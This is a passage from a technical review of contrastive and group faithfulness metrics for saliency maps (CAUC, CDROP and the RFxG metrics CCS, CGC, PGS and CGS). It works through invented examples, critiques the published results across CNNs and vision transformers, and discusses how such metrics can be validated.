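This objection is sound, and zeros are not the only problem. Squaring every value in a map keeps the pixels in the same order, but a pixel at 60% of the maximum falls to 36% and no longer counts as salient, so the same ranking can get a different CDROP. CAUC also depends on which other maps are in the comparison. The two-stage Grad-CAM map for "cello" scored 0.023 in the example above, but 0.0153 when Xie and colleagues compared it with a RISE map that had only 1,223 salient pixels. The score improved only because the sum had fewer terms. Averages over many photographs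 also depend on the comparison. On ResNet50, two-stage Grad-CAM has a CAUC of 5.78 thousandths in the table above and 3.11 thousandths in a comparison with other base methods.

Elisha and colleagues say that CDROP inherits these problems. They also distrust it because it ranks IIA only third, while their own metrics rank IIA first. This counts against CDROP only if we already know that IIA's maps are better.

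The third objection is that multiplying the two probabilities penalises a map when the foil starts with a low score. Elisha and colleagues write that this produces "misleadingly low" CAUC values. But a low CAUC is a good result, as their own table of results indicates, so a misleadingly low value would flatter the map. They prefer the difference $P(A)-P(B)$, which behaves almost identically in this situation:

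$$P(A)\,(1-P(B)) - \big[P(A)-P(B)\big] = P(B)\,(1-P(A)).$$

When $P(B)$ is close to zero, so is the right side, and both measures are close to $P(A)$. For the cello and the violin, the product starts at 0.821 and the difference at 0.818. If the probability of "violin" stays low, either measure closely follows the deletion curve for "cello", and a map of the whole instrument can score well without showing anything about violins. The objection as stated therefore gives no reason to prefer the difference.

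There is a better reason, which Elisha and colleagues touch on when they say that subtraction keeps the two terms apart. Once the target's probability is small, the product is close to zero whatever the foil does. Suppose that hiding one region of the husky photograph moves nearly all the probability to the malamute, and hiding another moves it to the tabby:

| Photograph | Husky | Malamute | Product | Difference |
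|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Malamute gains | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.005 | −0.85 |
| Tabby gains | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.00 |

Only the first region explains why the prediction is husky rather than malamute. The product barely separates the two regions, falling by 0.42 for the first and 0.37 for the second. The difference separates them more clearly, falling by 1.15 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

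Subtraction was not new, either. Zhang and colleagues had already used it to test Finer-CAM. Their measure, the relative confidence drop, can be written as

$$\big[P(A)-P(B)\big]_{\text{before}} - \big[P(A)-P(B)\big]_{\text{after}},$$

where $B$ is the most similar class. Because it takes account of the gap before masking, a photograph doesn't get a better or worse score merely because the classifier started out more confident about it. When they masked 10% of the pixels instead of 5%, Finer-CAM still led Grad-CAM on the 525 bird species, by 0.260 to 0.245.

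Neither the product nor the difference works well for an unlikely foil. Suppose that hiding a region raises the foil's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers the target's from 0.95 to 0.94. Both measures fall by only about 0.02, although the odds against the foil drop from 950:1 to 94:1. The difference between the two logits is the logarithm of those odds, so it would show the change clearly. It would also give weight to changes too small to affect any prediction, so it suits a user who has named an unlikely foil better than one who only wants to know what could change the label.

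## How do the four RFxG metrics work?

Elisha and colleagues designed one metric for each of four questions: "why sports car and not convertible?" (CCS), "why sports car and not other cars?" (CGC), "why car?" (PGS) and "why car and not truck?" (CGS). These metrics are meant to complement existing tests such as deletion, which cover "why sports car?" All four add and subtract probabilities instead of multiplying them as CAUC and CDROP do.

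### The shared procedure

The metrics differ in the map they test and in what they calculate from the classifier's output, but the steps are the same:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph. Its first choice is class A, and the highest-scoring other class in A's WordNet group is class B.
2. Compute a saliency map for the question.
3. Paint the top 10% of pixels black, run the classifier again and record the softmax probabilities.
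4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
5. Calculate the metric's formula at each of the nine levels and take the area under the resulting curve.

In symbols, the masked photograph is

$$x_\alpha = x \odot (1 - M^\alpha),$$

where $M^\alpha$ is 1 for every pixel in the most salient share $\alpha$ and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If we take the area as the average of the nine values, it stays on the same scale as the probabilities, which makes examples easier to follow.

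The range from 10% to 90% comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), which introduced Transformer Attribution. Chefer and colleagues recorded the share of photographs that the network still classified correctly. Elisha and colleagues instead record probabilities, which can show a loss of confidence even when the predicted label stays the same.

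The metrics hide the same number of pixels for every map at each level, so they avoid the threshold that made CAUC and CDROP depend on how a map's values are spread. But maps with many zeros are still a problem. If 60% of a map's pixels are exactly zero, the masks from 50% upwards include some of them in an arbitrary order.

The first step is also large, hiding about 5,000 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A map that ranks a husky's eyes in the top 1% can therefore get the same score as one that ranks them just inside the top 10%. This matters most for questions about similar classes, where the answer may be a small detail.

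Elisha and colleagues do not test their formulas on simple cases with a known answer. The criticisms below come from applying the formulas to invented probabilities, not from the paper's experiments.

### CCS: sports car against convertible

The Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, averaged over the masking levels:

$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big],$$

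where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the softmax probabilities of A and B. Higher is better.

For the question "why sports car and not convertible?", the mask comes from the map for the reverse question, why the photograph might show a convertible rather than a sports car. Hiding the evidence for "convertible" should widen the sports car's lead.

Some methods, such as Elisha and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM, compute a map from the difference between two logits and keep the negative values. With these methods, swapping the classes only reverses the sign of every value, so hiding the top tenth of one map's pixels hides the bottom tenth of the other's. In that case, CCS tests the sports car map by removing its least relevant pixels first and checking that the sports car keeps its lead.

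Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for "sports car" and 0.12 for "convertible". The car has a fixed roof, but a reflection on it looks a little like open sky. We hide one region at a time, adding empty background where necessary so that each mask covers 40% of the photograph:

| Hidden region | Sports car | Convertible | CCS at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only empty background | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
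| Reflection | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Roof | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Wheels | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The reflection scores highest, as it should, because it is the best evidence for "convertible". The roof is the best answer to "why sports car and not convertible?", but hiding it gives the lowest score in the table, which is what happens if someone uses the map for the wrong direction.

The first row shows a weakness of CCS, which never subtracts the gap in the original photograph. A useless map that hides only empty background scores 0.58, even though hiding it changes nothing. On a harder photograph, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, an excellent map might raise the gap from 0.05 to 0.40 and still score lower than the useless map did on the easy photograph.

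The starting gap is the same for all methods tested on the same network and photographs, so it can't change their ranking. It does affect comparisons between networks or datasets, because a network that is more confident in its first choice will tend to have a higher CCS even if its maps are no better.

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured a similar effect in a system that finds pedestrians in images from a moving car. For 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets, the area under the deletion curve correlated with the strength of the detection before any pixels were removed, at 0.70 and 0.82. In one dataset, the average area was 0.200 for the third of pedestrians detected most confidently and 0.083 for the least confident third. The simpler explanation for the larger area is that those curves started higher, not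 that the maps were worse. In CCS, by contrast, a high starting point improves the score.

The wheels in the table show a different problem. They support both classes about equally, so a faithful map of "why convertible rather than sports car?" should give them a score near zero, the same as the background. The question gives no reason to hide one before the other. But hiding the wheels scores 0.25 and hiding the background 0.58, because without wheels the classifier has less evidence of any car and both probabilities shrink. A method can therefore improve its CCS by leaving the parts that all cars share until last, which in effect mixes in some of the ordinary "why sports car?" map. At 90% masking, the score depends heavily on whether the remaining tenth of the photograph is enough to recognise a sports car.

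### CGC: sports car against the other cars

For the three metrics that involve groups, take the same photograph and suppose that there are five classes of car and five of truck. The convertible is now one of the four other cars:

| Hidden region | Sports car | Four other cars | Five trucks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Low body | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
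| Wheels | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Sloping rear | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Most of the car | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The low body distinguishes a sports car from other cars, so hiding it moves probability to other cars. A truck would have a load bed in place of the sloping rear, so hiding the rear moves probability to trucks. When the wheels are hidden, the classifier mostly predicts something that is neither a car nor a truck.

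Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) combines the predicted class's loss with the average gain of the other classes in its group:

$$\text{CGC} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x_\alpha)-f_k(x)\big) + \big(f_A(x)-f_A(x_\alpha)\big)\right)\right].$$

For this metric, $G_A$ excludes the sports car, although Elisha and colleagues use the same symbol for the complete group in PGS. If an implementation included the sports car by mistake, its loss would count in its favour in the second term and partly against it in the first.

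When we hide the low body, the sports car loses 0.40 and the other four cars gain 0.30 in total, an average of 0.075 each. CGC is half the sum of 0.40 and 0.075, or 0.2375. When we hide the wheels, the sports car again loses 0.40, but the other four cars lose 0.10 in total, an average of 0.025 each. CGC is then half the difference between 0.40 and 0.025, or 0.1875.

This improves on deletion, which would score the two regions equally. However, the CGC scores differ by only 0.05, even though the other cars end up with five times as much probability in one case as in the other. Their gain has little effect because the formula divides it by the number of classes but does not divide the sports car's loss. The actual car group has ten classes, so with nine other cars the two scores would be about 0.217 and 0.194. In a group of a hundred or more classes, they would be nearly equal.

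The formula can also rank the regions wrongly. Hiding most of the car lowers the sports car's probability by 0.65 and the other cars' total by 0.15. That gives a CGC of 0.306, the best score so far, although the other cars gained no probability. A user who asks "why sports car and not other cars?" would learn much more from a map that highlights the low body.

### PGS: any car at all

The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is the average loss of probability over all the classes in the group, including the sports car:

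$$\text{PGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\frac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\right].$$

Hiding the wheels lowers the total probability of the five car classes from 0.90 to 0.40, so PGS is 0.50 divided by 5, or 0.10. Hiding the low body lowers the total only to 0.80, so PGS is 0.02. The metric therefore separates evidence for any car from evidence for a particular kind of car. Hiding most of the car gives the highest PGS, 0.16, which is reasonable for the question "why car?".

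The difficulty with PGS is that its maximum shrinks as the group grows. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the classes in a group cannot lose more than 1 in total, and their average loss cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of classes in the group. Elisha and colleagues require at least five classes in a group, which limits PGS to 0.20. The limit is 0.10 for their car group of ten classes, and it would be below 0.01 for a group like Wen's 116 types of dog.

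As a result, a perfect map can score lower than a mediocre one. If a map removes all the evidence for a ten-class group and the group's probability falls from 0.90 to 0, PGS is 0.09. A map that lowers a five-class group's probability from 0.90 to 0.40 gets 0.10. This doesn't matter when we compare methods on a single photograph, because the group size is the same for all of them. But an average over many photographs gives small groups more weight, so a method that does well on small groups has an advantage. That advantage comes from how finely the label list divides each subject, not from how the classifier works.

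### CGS: cars against trucks

The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) averages the first group's loss and the second group's gain:

$$\text{CGS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big) + \frac{1}{|G_B|}\sum_{j\in G_B}\big(f_j(x_\alpha)-f_j(x)\big)\right)\right].$$

Hiding the sloping rear makes the five car classes lose 0.50 in total, an average of 0.10 each, and the five truck classes gain 0.44, an average of 0.088 each. CGS is the mean of the average loss and the average gain, 0.094. It is 0.079 for hiding most of the car, 0.047 for the wheels and 0.016 for the low body. CGS is highest for the sloping rear, which is the right region for these two groups.

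CGS might favor the wrong region if the groups had different sizes. If the trucks consisted of 50 classes with the same total probability, their average gain would be ten times smaller. The score for the sloping rear would then fall to 0.054, below the score for most of the car, which would hardly change, at 0.080. Like PGS, CGS can't exceed 0.20 when each group has at least five classes, because it is the mean of two averages that each have that limit.

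The choice of the second group therefore affects both the question and the scale. Elisha and colleagues list rules for choosing class A, class B and A's group, but none for choosing the second group. The choice is obvious when a user asks about trucks, but a benchmark of thousands of photographs needs a rule, and two teams using different rules could get different results from the same maps.

Even with groups of equal size, CGS gives the wheels half the score of the sloping rear. Hiding the wheels leaves cars at 0.40 and trucks at 0.03, so cars are still about 13 times as likely as trucks, compared with 15 times in the original photograph. The wheels therefore barely help explain why the classifier chose a car over a truck, but they score well because cars started with a much higher probability than trucks and so had more to lose.

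### How to repair the formulas

The simplest repair for the group metrics is to use each group's total probability instead of the average per class. For CGC this produces the right order:

| Hidden region | CGC as published | CGC with the group total |
|---|---|---|
| Low body | 0.238 | 0.35 |
| Wheels | 0.188 | 0.15 |
| Sloping rear | 0.175 | 0.13 |
| Most of the car | 0.306 | 0.25 |

With totals, PGS and CGS can be as high as 1 for groups of any size, and adding an unlikely class to a group hardly changes the score. Using totals would also make the metrics more like the maps they test, because Elisha and colleagues build their group maps from sums of class scores.

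The repaired metrics are close to existing ones. PGS becomes the AOPC of the group's probability, apart from the choice of masking levels. CGC and CGS become half the relative confidence drop that Zhang and colleagues used for Finer-CAM, applied to groups instead of single rival classes. This similarity may be an advantage, since researchers already know how such measures behave.

For CCS, we can subtract the gap in the original photograph:

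$$\text{CCS}_{\text{change}} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\big(f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big)-\big(f_A(x)-f_B(x)\big)\Big].$$

Hiding empty background now scores 0, hiding the reflection scores 0.16, and a negative score means the sports car's lead has shrunk. Confidence still has some influence, because a gap of 0.58 can grow by at most 0.42, while a gap of 0.05 can grow by up to 0.95. The harder photographs would now have more influence on the average.

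Another option is to divide by a reference value, as researchers have done for other removal tests. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for a model that processes images and text, rescales each deletion score using the model's outputs for a blank image and the original. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with small artificial models that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on the model, so comparing models by their raw scores can be misleading. Its normalised version allows such comparisons but takes a lot of computation.

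Dividing by a small reference value can make results unstable, as Florez-Zela found when he divided by the starting score for weak detections. His main solution was to compare the two datasets only within groups of pedestrians with similar starting scores. In the three middle groups, the average areas still differed by 0.034 to 0.048, so the starting score had not caused the entire difference between the datasets. Researchers using CCS could likewise compare networks only on photographs with similar starting gaps.

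The relative probability that Eriksson and colleagues used for pairs of birds, $f_A/(f_A+f_B)$, solves the problem of the wheels, which remains if we subtract the starting gap or use totals. For the sports car, it is 0.85 in the original photograph and 0.86 without the wheels, so hiding evidence that both classes share hardly changes it. It rises to 0.95 without the reflection and falls to 0.49 without the roof. For cars against trucks, the cars' share is 0.94 in the original, 0.93 without the wheels and 0.44 without the sloping rear.

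The relative probability has a weakness too. When most of the photograph is black, both classes may have probabilities near zero, so tiny changes in either can change the ratio a lot. A researcher could stop the curve once the sum of the two probabilities falls below some minimum, or report the sum next to the ratio. Stopping the curve requires a threshold again, but this one depends on the classifier's output rather than the values in the map.

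### The unexplained scale of the published scores

For the COCO photographs, the ConvNeXt network and the IIA method, Elisha and colleagues report these scores:

| CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.20 | 5.25 | 46.57 | 36.38 |

Elisha and colleagues state no unit for these scores, and reading them as percentages puts some above their limits. A PGS of 46.57% would be an average loss of 0.466 per class, more than twice the limit of 0.20 that follows from the formula and the minimum group size. A CGS of 36.38% would also be well above its limit. Percentages would otherwise be the obvious guess, because Elisha and colleagues cite the approach to "perturbation scaling" of Chefer and colleagues, who report their areas in percent.

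The term "area under the curve" doesn't determine the scale either, because studies measure the horizontal axis differently. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, measures it in percent of pixels removed, from 0 to 90, so a probability that stayed at 1 would have an area of 90. On an axis from 10 to 90, the highest possible PGS for a group of five would be 0.20 times 80, or 16, which is still too low.

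Three other calculations could produce a PGS of 46.57:

- The metric might use the group's total probability. The group would then lose 0.466 on average, which is entirely plausible.
- It might divide each class's loss by that class's original probability. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which describe an earlier set of tests by three of the same researchers, divide by the original score in one metric, the average drop. The published formula for PGS contains no such division.
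- It might add up the nine percentages instead of averaging them. The average loss per class would then be about 0.05.

The results are hard to reconcile with a single multiplier for all four metrics. To keep PGS within its limit of 0.20, the multiplier would have to be at least 233. A CGC of 5.25 would then correspond to an average of at most 0.023 before scaling. If the other classes in the group stayed about the same, the predicted class would have lost less than 0.05 of its probability on average, even though the masks covered between 10% and 90% of the photograph. Such a small loss is difficult to believe for a map that is supposed to mark the evidence for that class. Either the metrics have different multipliers, or at least one of them was calculated differently from its published formula.

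The scale therefore remains unexplained. Anyone reproducing the scores would first need to check in the released code how the area is computed and whether the classes in a group are averaged or added. Without those details, a PGS of 46.57 can't be read as a loss of 46.57 percentage points or compared with a CGC of 5.25. Comparing methods within one column is safer, provided they were all scored the same way.

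## What did the tests across methods and architectures find?

Elisha and colleagues applied their four metrics to two CNNs (ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small). They used photographs from ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and Microsoft's COCO, where some photographs show several labelled objects. VOC and COCO have their own short lists of labels, but the team used ImageNet labels for all three collections. They left out photographs from VOC categories without an ImageNet counterpart, such as horses and people, and treated ViT-Base's top prediction as the correct label for the rest.

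The foil was always the runner-up from the same WordNet group. The team tested five methods on the CNNs and five on the transformers. One of the transformer methods, Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), extends Transformer Attribution to models that process both images and text. Another, which the paper calls "Rollout", is actually gradient rollout, according to the appendix, so it is specific to a class.

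These are the scores on ImageNet for one network of each kind. Higher is better in every column.

| Network | Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | IIA | 25.1 | 5.38 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| | Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.52 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| | Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.40 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| | SHAP | 15.9 | 3.32 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.68 | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-Base | IIA | 20.1 | 4.51 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
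| | Transformer Attribution | 18.5 | 4.07 | 37.2 | 27.1 |
| | GAE | 18.2 | 3.99 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
| | Gradient rollout | 14.7 | 3.15 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| | Grad-CAM | 12.5 | 2.70 | 26.8 | 20.6 |

IIA has the highest score in all 48 combinations of network, image collection and metric. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it beats Grad-CAM by 8% on PGS and 19% on CGC. Elisha and colleagues say the differences they report are statistically significant, but they give no standard errors.

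### Why does IIA come first?

Elisha and colleagues attribute IIA's lead to its use of several layers of the network, which lets it pick up evidence at different scales. Barkan and colleagues had found in 2023 that combining layers helped, as measured by the area under the deletion curve for ResNet-101, where lower is better. The area was 15.3 when they faded in only the photograph, 14.4 with only the last layer's feature maps, 12.8 with both, and 12.2 when they added the second-to-last layer.

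However, a variant that faded in the photograph and the second-to-last layer, but not the last layer, did better still, with an area of 10.3. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to the earlier layer's finer grid, which has 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. This variant did worse than the standard double version on their other tests, except for one that also removes the most salient pixels first. The resolution of a map can therefore affect a removal test as much as the number of layers used to make it.

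Three of the four people who designed the RFxG metrics also developed IIA. They used default settings for all the methods and adapted several of the other methods to contrastive and group questions themselves. This is common practice, but developers know their own method best, so IIA's lead would be more convincing if another team reproduced it.

The results for Integrated Gradients show that such details can matter a lot. Elisha and colleagues attribute its low scores to coarse, diffuse maps, citing the 2023 paper on IIA by Barkan and colleagues. But in that paper, Barkan and colleagues described the maps as granular and sparse, and they found the method competitive on deletion.

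A later paper from the group even reverses part of the ranking. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, introduce a method that builds a map from recognisable parts of an object, such as a yellow beak. They compare it with eight earlier methods, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet among other networks and datasets. These are the deletion scores in the two papers for the five methods they share:

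| Method | *Rethinking Saliency Maps* | *ConEx* |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 9.53 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 11.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 12.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 11.54 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 15.48 |

Integrated Gradients moves from fourth place to second. The two papers probably used different settings for the method or for the deletion test. The last place of Integrated Gradients on the new metrics could also depend on the settings.

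IIA remains first among these five in both papers, but it did less well on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose body parts researchers can remove individually without leaving black holes in the picture. On this test in *ConEx*, IIA was second only to the new method at distinguishing between classes. It was slightly behind Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, at covering all the important parts (0.74 against 0.76) and at covering only those parts (0.59 against 0.61). These results support the claim that IIA is strong on contrastive questions, but not that it leads on every aspect of faithfulness.

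### Are group questions easier to answer?

Every method scores higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC. Elisha and colleagues conclude that explaining a group, such as "car", is easier than explaining what distinguishes one class from similar classes.

The scores cannot show this, because the metrics have different formulas and ranges. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, hiding most of the car gave a CGC of 0.306 and a PGS of 0.16, so under the published formulas the same damage to the photograph scores almost twice as high on the supposedly harder question. In the reported scores, PGS is higher instead, at 46.2 compared with a CGC of 5.38 for IIA on ResNet-50. This is another sign that the software calculates something other than the published formulas, or scales the metrics differently.

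Elisha and colleagues also infer from the higher CCS scores that contrasting a class with one rival may be easier than contrasting it with its whole group. But CCS, unlike CGC, includes the gap between the two classes in the original photograph, so it would tend to be higher even if contrasting a class with one rival were no easier.

The conclusion about groups may still be true. Wen found that networks rarely confuse broad categories, so a photograph of a car probably contains plenty of evidence against "bird". To test the conclusion, researchers would need each metric's scores for a random map and for the best possible map, but the published tables contain neither. Without the random map's score, we also can't tell whether the lowest scores, such as the 13.5 for Integrated Gradients on CCS, are better than chance.

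### Four metrics with one ranking

For the transformers, the order of the five methods is the same on all four metrics, for both networks and all three image collections. The order for the CNNs changes in only one of 24 cases, where Score-CAM narrowly beats Grad-CAM on PGS for ConvNeXt-Base and COCO.

Knowing that the rankings are stable is useful because Tomsett and colleagues had found that metrics for saliency maps can be statistically unreliable. But Elisha and colleagues also say that their results expose key differences in how methods behave across the two axes of the taxonomy, and the rankings show no such differences. None of the transformer methods moved down the list from PGS to CCS, as a method would have if it were good at "why car?" but poor at "why sports car and not convertible?"

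The gaps vary a little more. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients gets 50% of IIA's score on CGC and 65% on CGS. This difference is weak evidence that the metrics measure different things, because they have different scales and starting points.

The identical rankings have at least two possible explanations, and the published results fit both. A method that is good at finding evidence for one question may also be good at finding it for the others. Or the scores may depend mainly on something the questions have in common. In the earlier example, CGC, PGS and CGS all gave high scores for hiding most of the car, although this was the best answer only to "why car?". A method whose masks quickly make the car unrecognisable could therefore do well on all three.

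Some of the scores are also stable to a surprising degree. These are the CCS scores for two closely related methods:

| Network | Method | COCO | ImageNet | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Transformer Attribution | 17.81 | 18.47 | 18.47 |
| | GAE | 17.58 | 18.24 | 18.24 |
| | Difference | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ViT-Small | Transformer Attribution | 17.79 | 18.45 | 18.31 |
| | GAE | 17.51 | 18.17 | 18.03 |
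| | Difference | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The differences on PGS are nearly as regular, at 0.62 or 0.63 for ViT-Base and 0.56 or 0.57 for ViT-Small. We would normally expect averages over three separate sets of photographs to vary more. Elisha and colleagues do not comment on the pattern, and there may be a simple explanation. But it would be unwise to rely on small differences between methods until someone reruns the released code.

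### IIA's third place on CDROP

Elisha and colleagues also scored the CNN maps with deletion and the three earlier contrastive metrics. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the methods finished in this order:

| Metrics | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, CAUC, CDS | IIA | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
| CDROP | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | IIA | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
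| CCS, CGC, PGS, CGS | IIA | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |

The new metrics agree with deletion on eight of the ten pairs of methods. The exceptions are Grad-CAM against Score-CAM and SHAP against Integrated Gradients. Both disagreements also appear with PGS, which uses no rival class or group, so contrast alone can't explain them. They may come from how the team adapted the methods or from different settings for the removal tests.

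IIA scores 7.85 on CDROP, behind Score-CAM at 8.40 and Grad-CAM at 8.15. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising and inconsistent with how focused and contrastive IIA's maps look. They suggest that CDROP may not measure how well a focused map separates the classes, and they treat this as a reason to prefer CCS and CGC.

This argument works only if IIA's maps are in fact better, and someone who trusted CDROP could equally conclude that CCS and CGC overrate IIA. The maps' appearance doesn't show which conclusion is right, because by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

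A better argument against CDROP is that its threshold may penalise sharply focused maps. Such a map may have few pixels above half its highest value, so removing them may leave much of the evidence in place. CDROP also makes no allowance for size below 5% of the photograph, so a map that marks 1% gets no more credit than one that marks 5%. IIA could score worse for these reasons even if it ranked the pixels perfectly. Elisha and colleagues don't report how many pixels counted as salient for each method, which would have allowed a check.

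### The missing comparison

The tests applied each of the four metrics only to maps made for that metric's question. For example, Grad-CAM's CCS score comes from a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. No table shows how an ordinary map of "convertible" would score on CCS, which requires a contrastive map.

This is the most serious gap in the experiment. To show that CCS detects what deletion misses, Elisha and colleagues would need to find that contrastive maps score clearly higher on it than ordinary maps from the same method. If ordinary Grad-CAM also scored about 22.6, CCS would only be comparing methods in general, as deletion already does, and not detecting the difference between the two questions.

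Earlier researchers compared ordinary maps with contrastive ones, Xie and colleagues using CAUC and Zhang and colleagues using the relative confidence drop. Both metrics favoured the teams' own methods, but the results at least show that the metrics respond to the change in map type. The same test would be easy to add for CCS because the ordinary versions of the methods already exist.

### Do transformers get worse maps?

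IIA's scores on ImageNet are 15% to 20% lower for ViT-Base than for ResNet-50, depending on the metric, and Grad-CAM's CCS score is 45% lower. Eriksson and colleagues also got poor maps from Grad-CAM on transformers. Gradient rollout did better than Grad-CAM in their study, and here it does better on all four RFxG metrics.

The lower scores for IIA are harder to interpret. The maps may be less faithful, or the transformers may cope better with black patches, so that hiding the same share of the photograph does less damage. The deletion results that Barkan and colleagues published in 2023 do not clearly support either explanation. With the triple version of IIA on ImageNet, the areas for the predicted class were:

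| Network | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 12.74 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 11.29 |
| ViT-Base | 12.25 |
| ViT-Small | 10.31 |

ViT-Small has the smallest area of the four models. If the transformers had much less faithful maps or were much harder to disturb, their probabilities should have stayed high for longer, giving them larger areas.

Differences in confidence could reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose a CNN gives its top class a probability of 0.80 before masking and a transformer gives its top class 0.65. As the pixels disappear, both probabilities average 0.12. The deletion areas are the same, but the CNN's probability has fallen by an average of 0.68 and the transformer's by 0.53. CGC, PGS and CGS measure changes from the original photograph, so they would tend to be lower for the transformer. CCS would also tend to be lower, because a less confident network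 usually starts with a smaller gap between the two classes.

This is only a possibility, because Elisha and colleagues do not report the probabilities before masking. The 2023 tests also used ResNet-101, a larger network than ResNet-50, and IIA itself differs slightly between the two kinds of network. The lower scores are therefore not good evidence that transformers are harder to explain.

### Other fills

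Elisha and colleagues published scores only for black pixels, but they repeated the tests with other fills, including blur, noise and inpainting. They report similar results on all four metrics and conclude that their findings do not depend on the fill.

*ConEx* reports a similar check on insertion and deletion, using black, two kinds of noise, blur and patches from other photographs to fill the hidden pixels. The differences between methods varied by less than 2% across these fills. This makes the claim about the RFxG metrics more believable, although the check used different metrics and comes from the same group.

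The fill can also have a large effect even when the order of the methods stays the same. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, the same two methods performed best with every fill, but with black patches they barely beat a random ranking. Elisha and colleagues could not have noticed a similar effect from the order of the methods alone.

The other limits they name are that they tested only image classifiers and only methods that produce a single map for each question. They suggest extending the taxonomy to text and to recommendation systems, where a user might ask why a shop recommended one item rather than another.

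### Has anyone else used the metrics?

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have reproduced the experiment or adopted the four metrics, which is not surprising because the paper only appeared at AAAI in March 2026. Arrighi and colleagues, for example, did not use the metrics to measure contrastivity in their April study.

The group's own later work has not used the metrics much yet either. *ConEx*, which shares three of its four authors with the RFxG paper, tests faithfulness mainly with insertion, deletion and FunnyBirds. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, cite the RFxG paper as related work on evaluating saliency maps. Their paper is about keeping a network's explanations stable while it learns new tasks.

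## How can a faithfulness metric itself be validated?

In the RFxG tests, all four metrics ranked the transformer methods in the same order on every network and image collection. This is evidence that the metrics are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A metric that only rewarded maps for marking the centre of the photograph would also rank methods in much the same order every time, even though it never used the classifier.

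Tomsett and colleagues borrowed the distinction between reliability and validity from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. To check a metric's validity directly, we would need the true saliency map for each image, which is what saliency methods try to estimate. Researchers have therefore used indirect checks.

### Do images, methods and metrics agree?

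Tomsett and colleagues ran three reliability checks on CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. They trained a CNN that classified 86% of the test images correctly, then made maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods, including plain gradients and a version of SHAP. A fifth set of maps came from an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least salient pixels first. They also used a metric that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effects with the pixels' saliency.

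The first check was whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same order and about 0 if the orders are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the most salient pixels removed first. Without the edge detector, which this metric consistently ranked low, alpha fell to 0.37. With random colours as the fill instead of the average colour, it was only 0.13.

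The second check was whether an image that scores well with one saliency method also scores well with the others. The average correlation between methods ranged from 0.13 for the one-pixel metric to 0.67 for AOPC.

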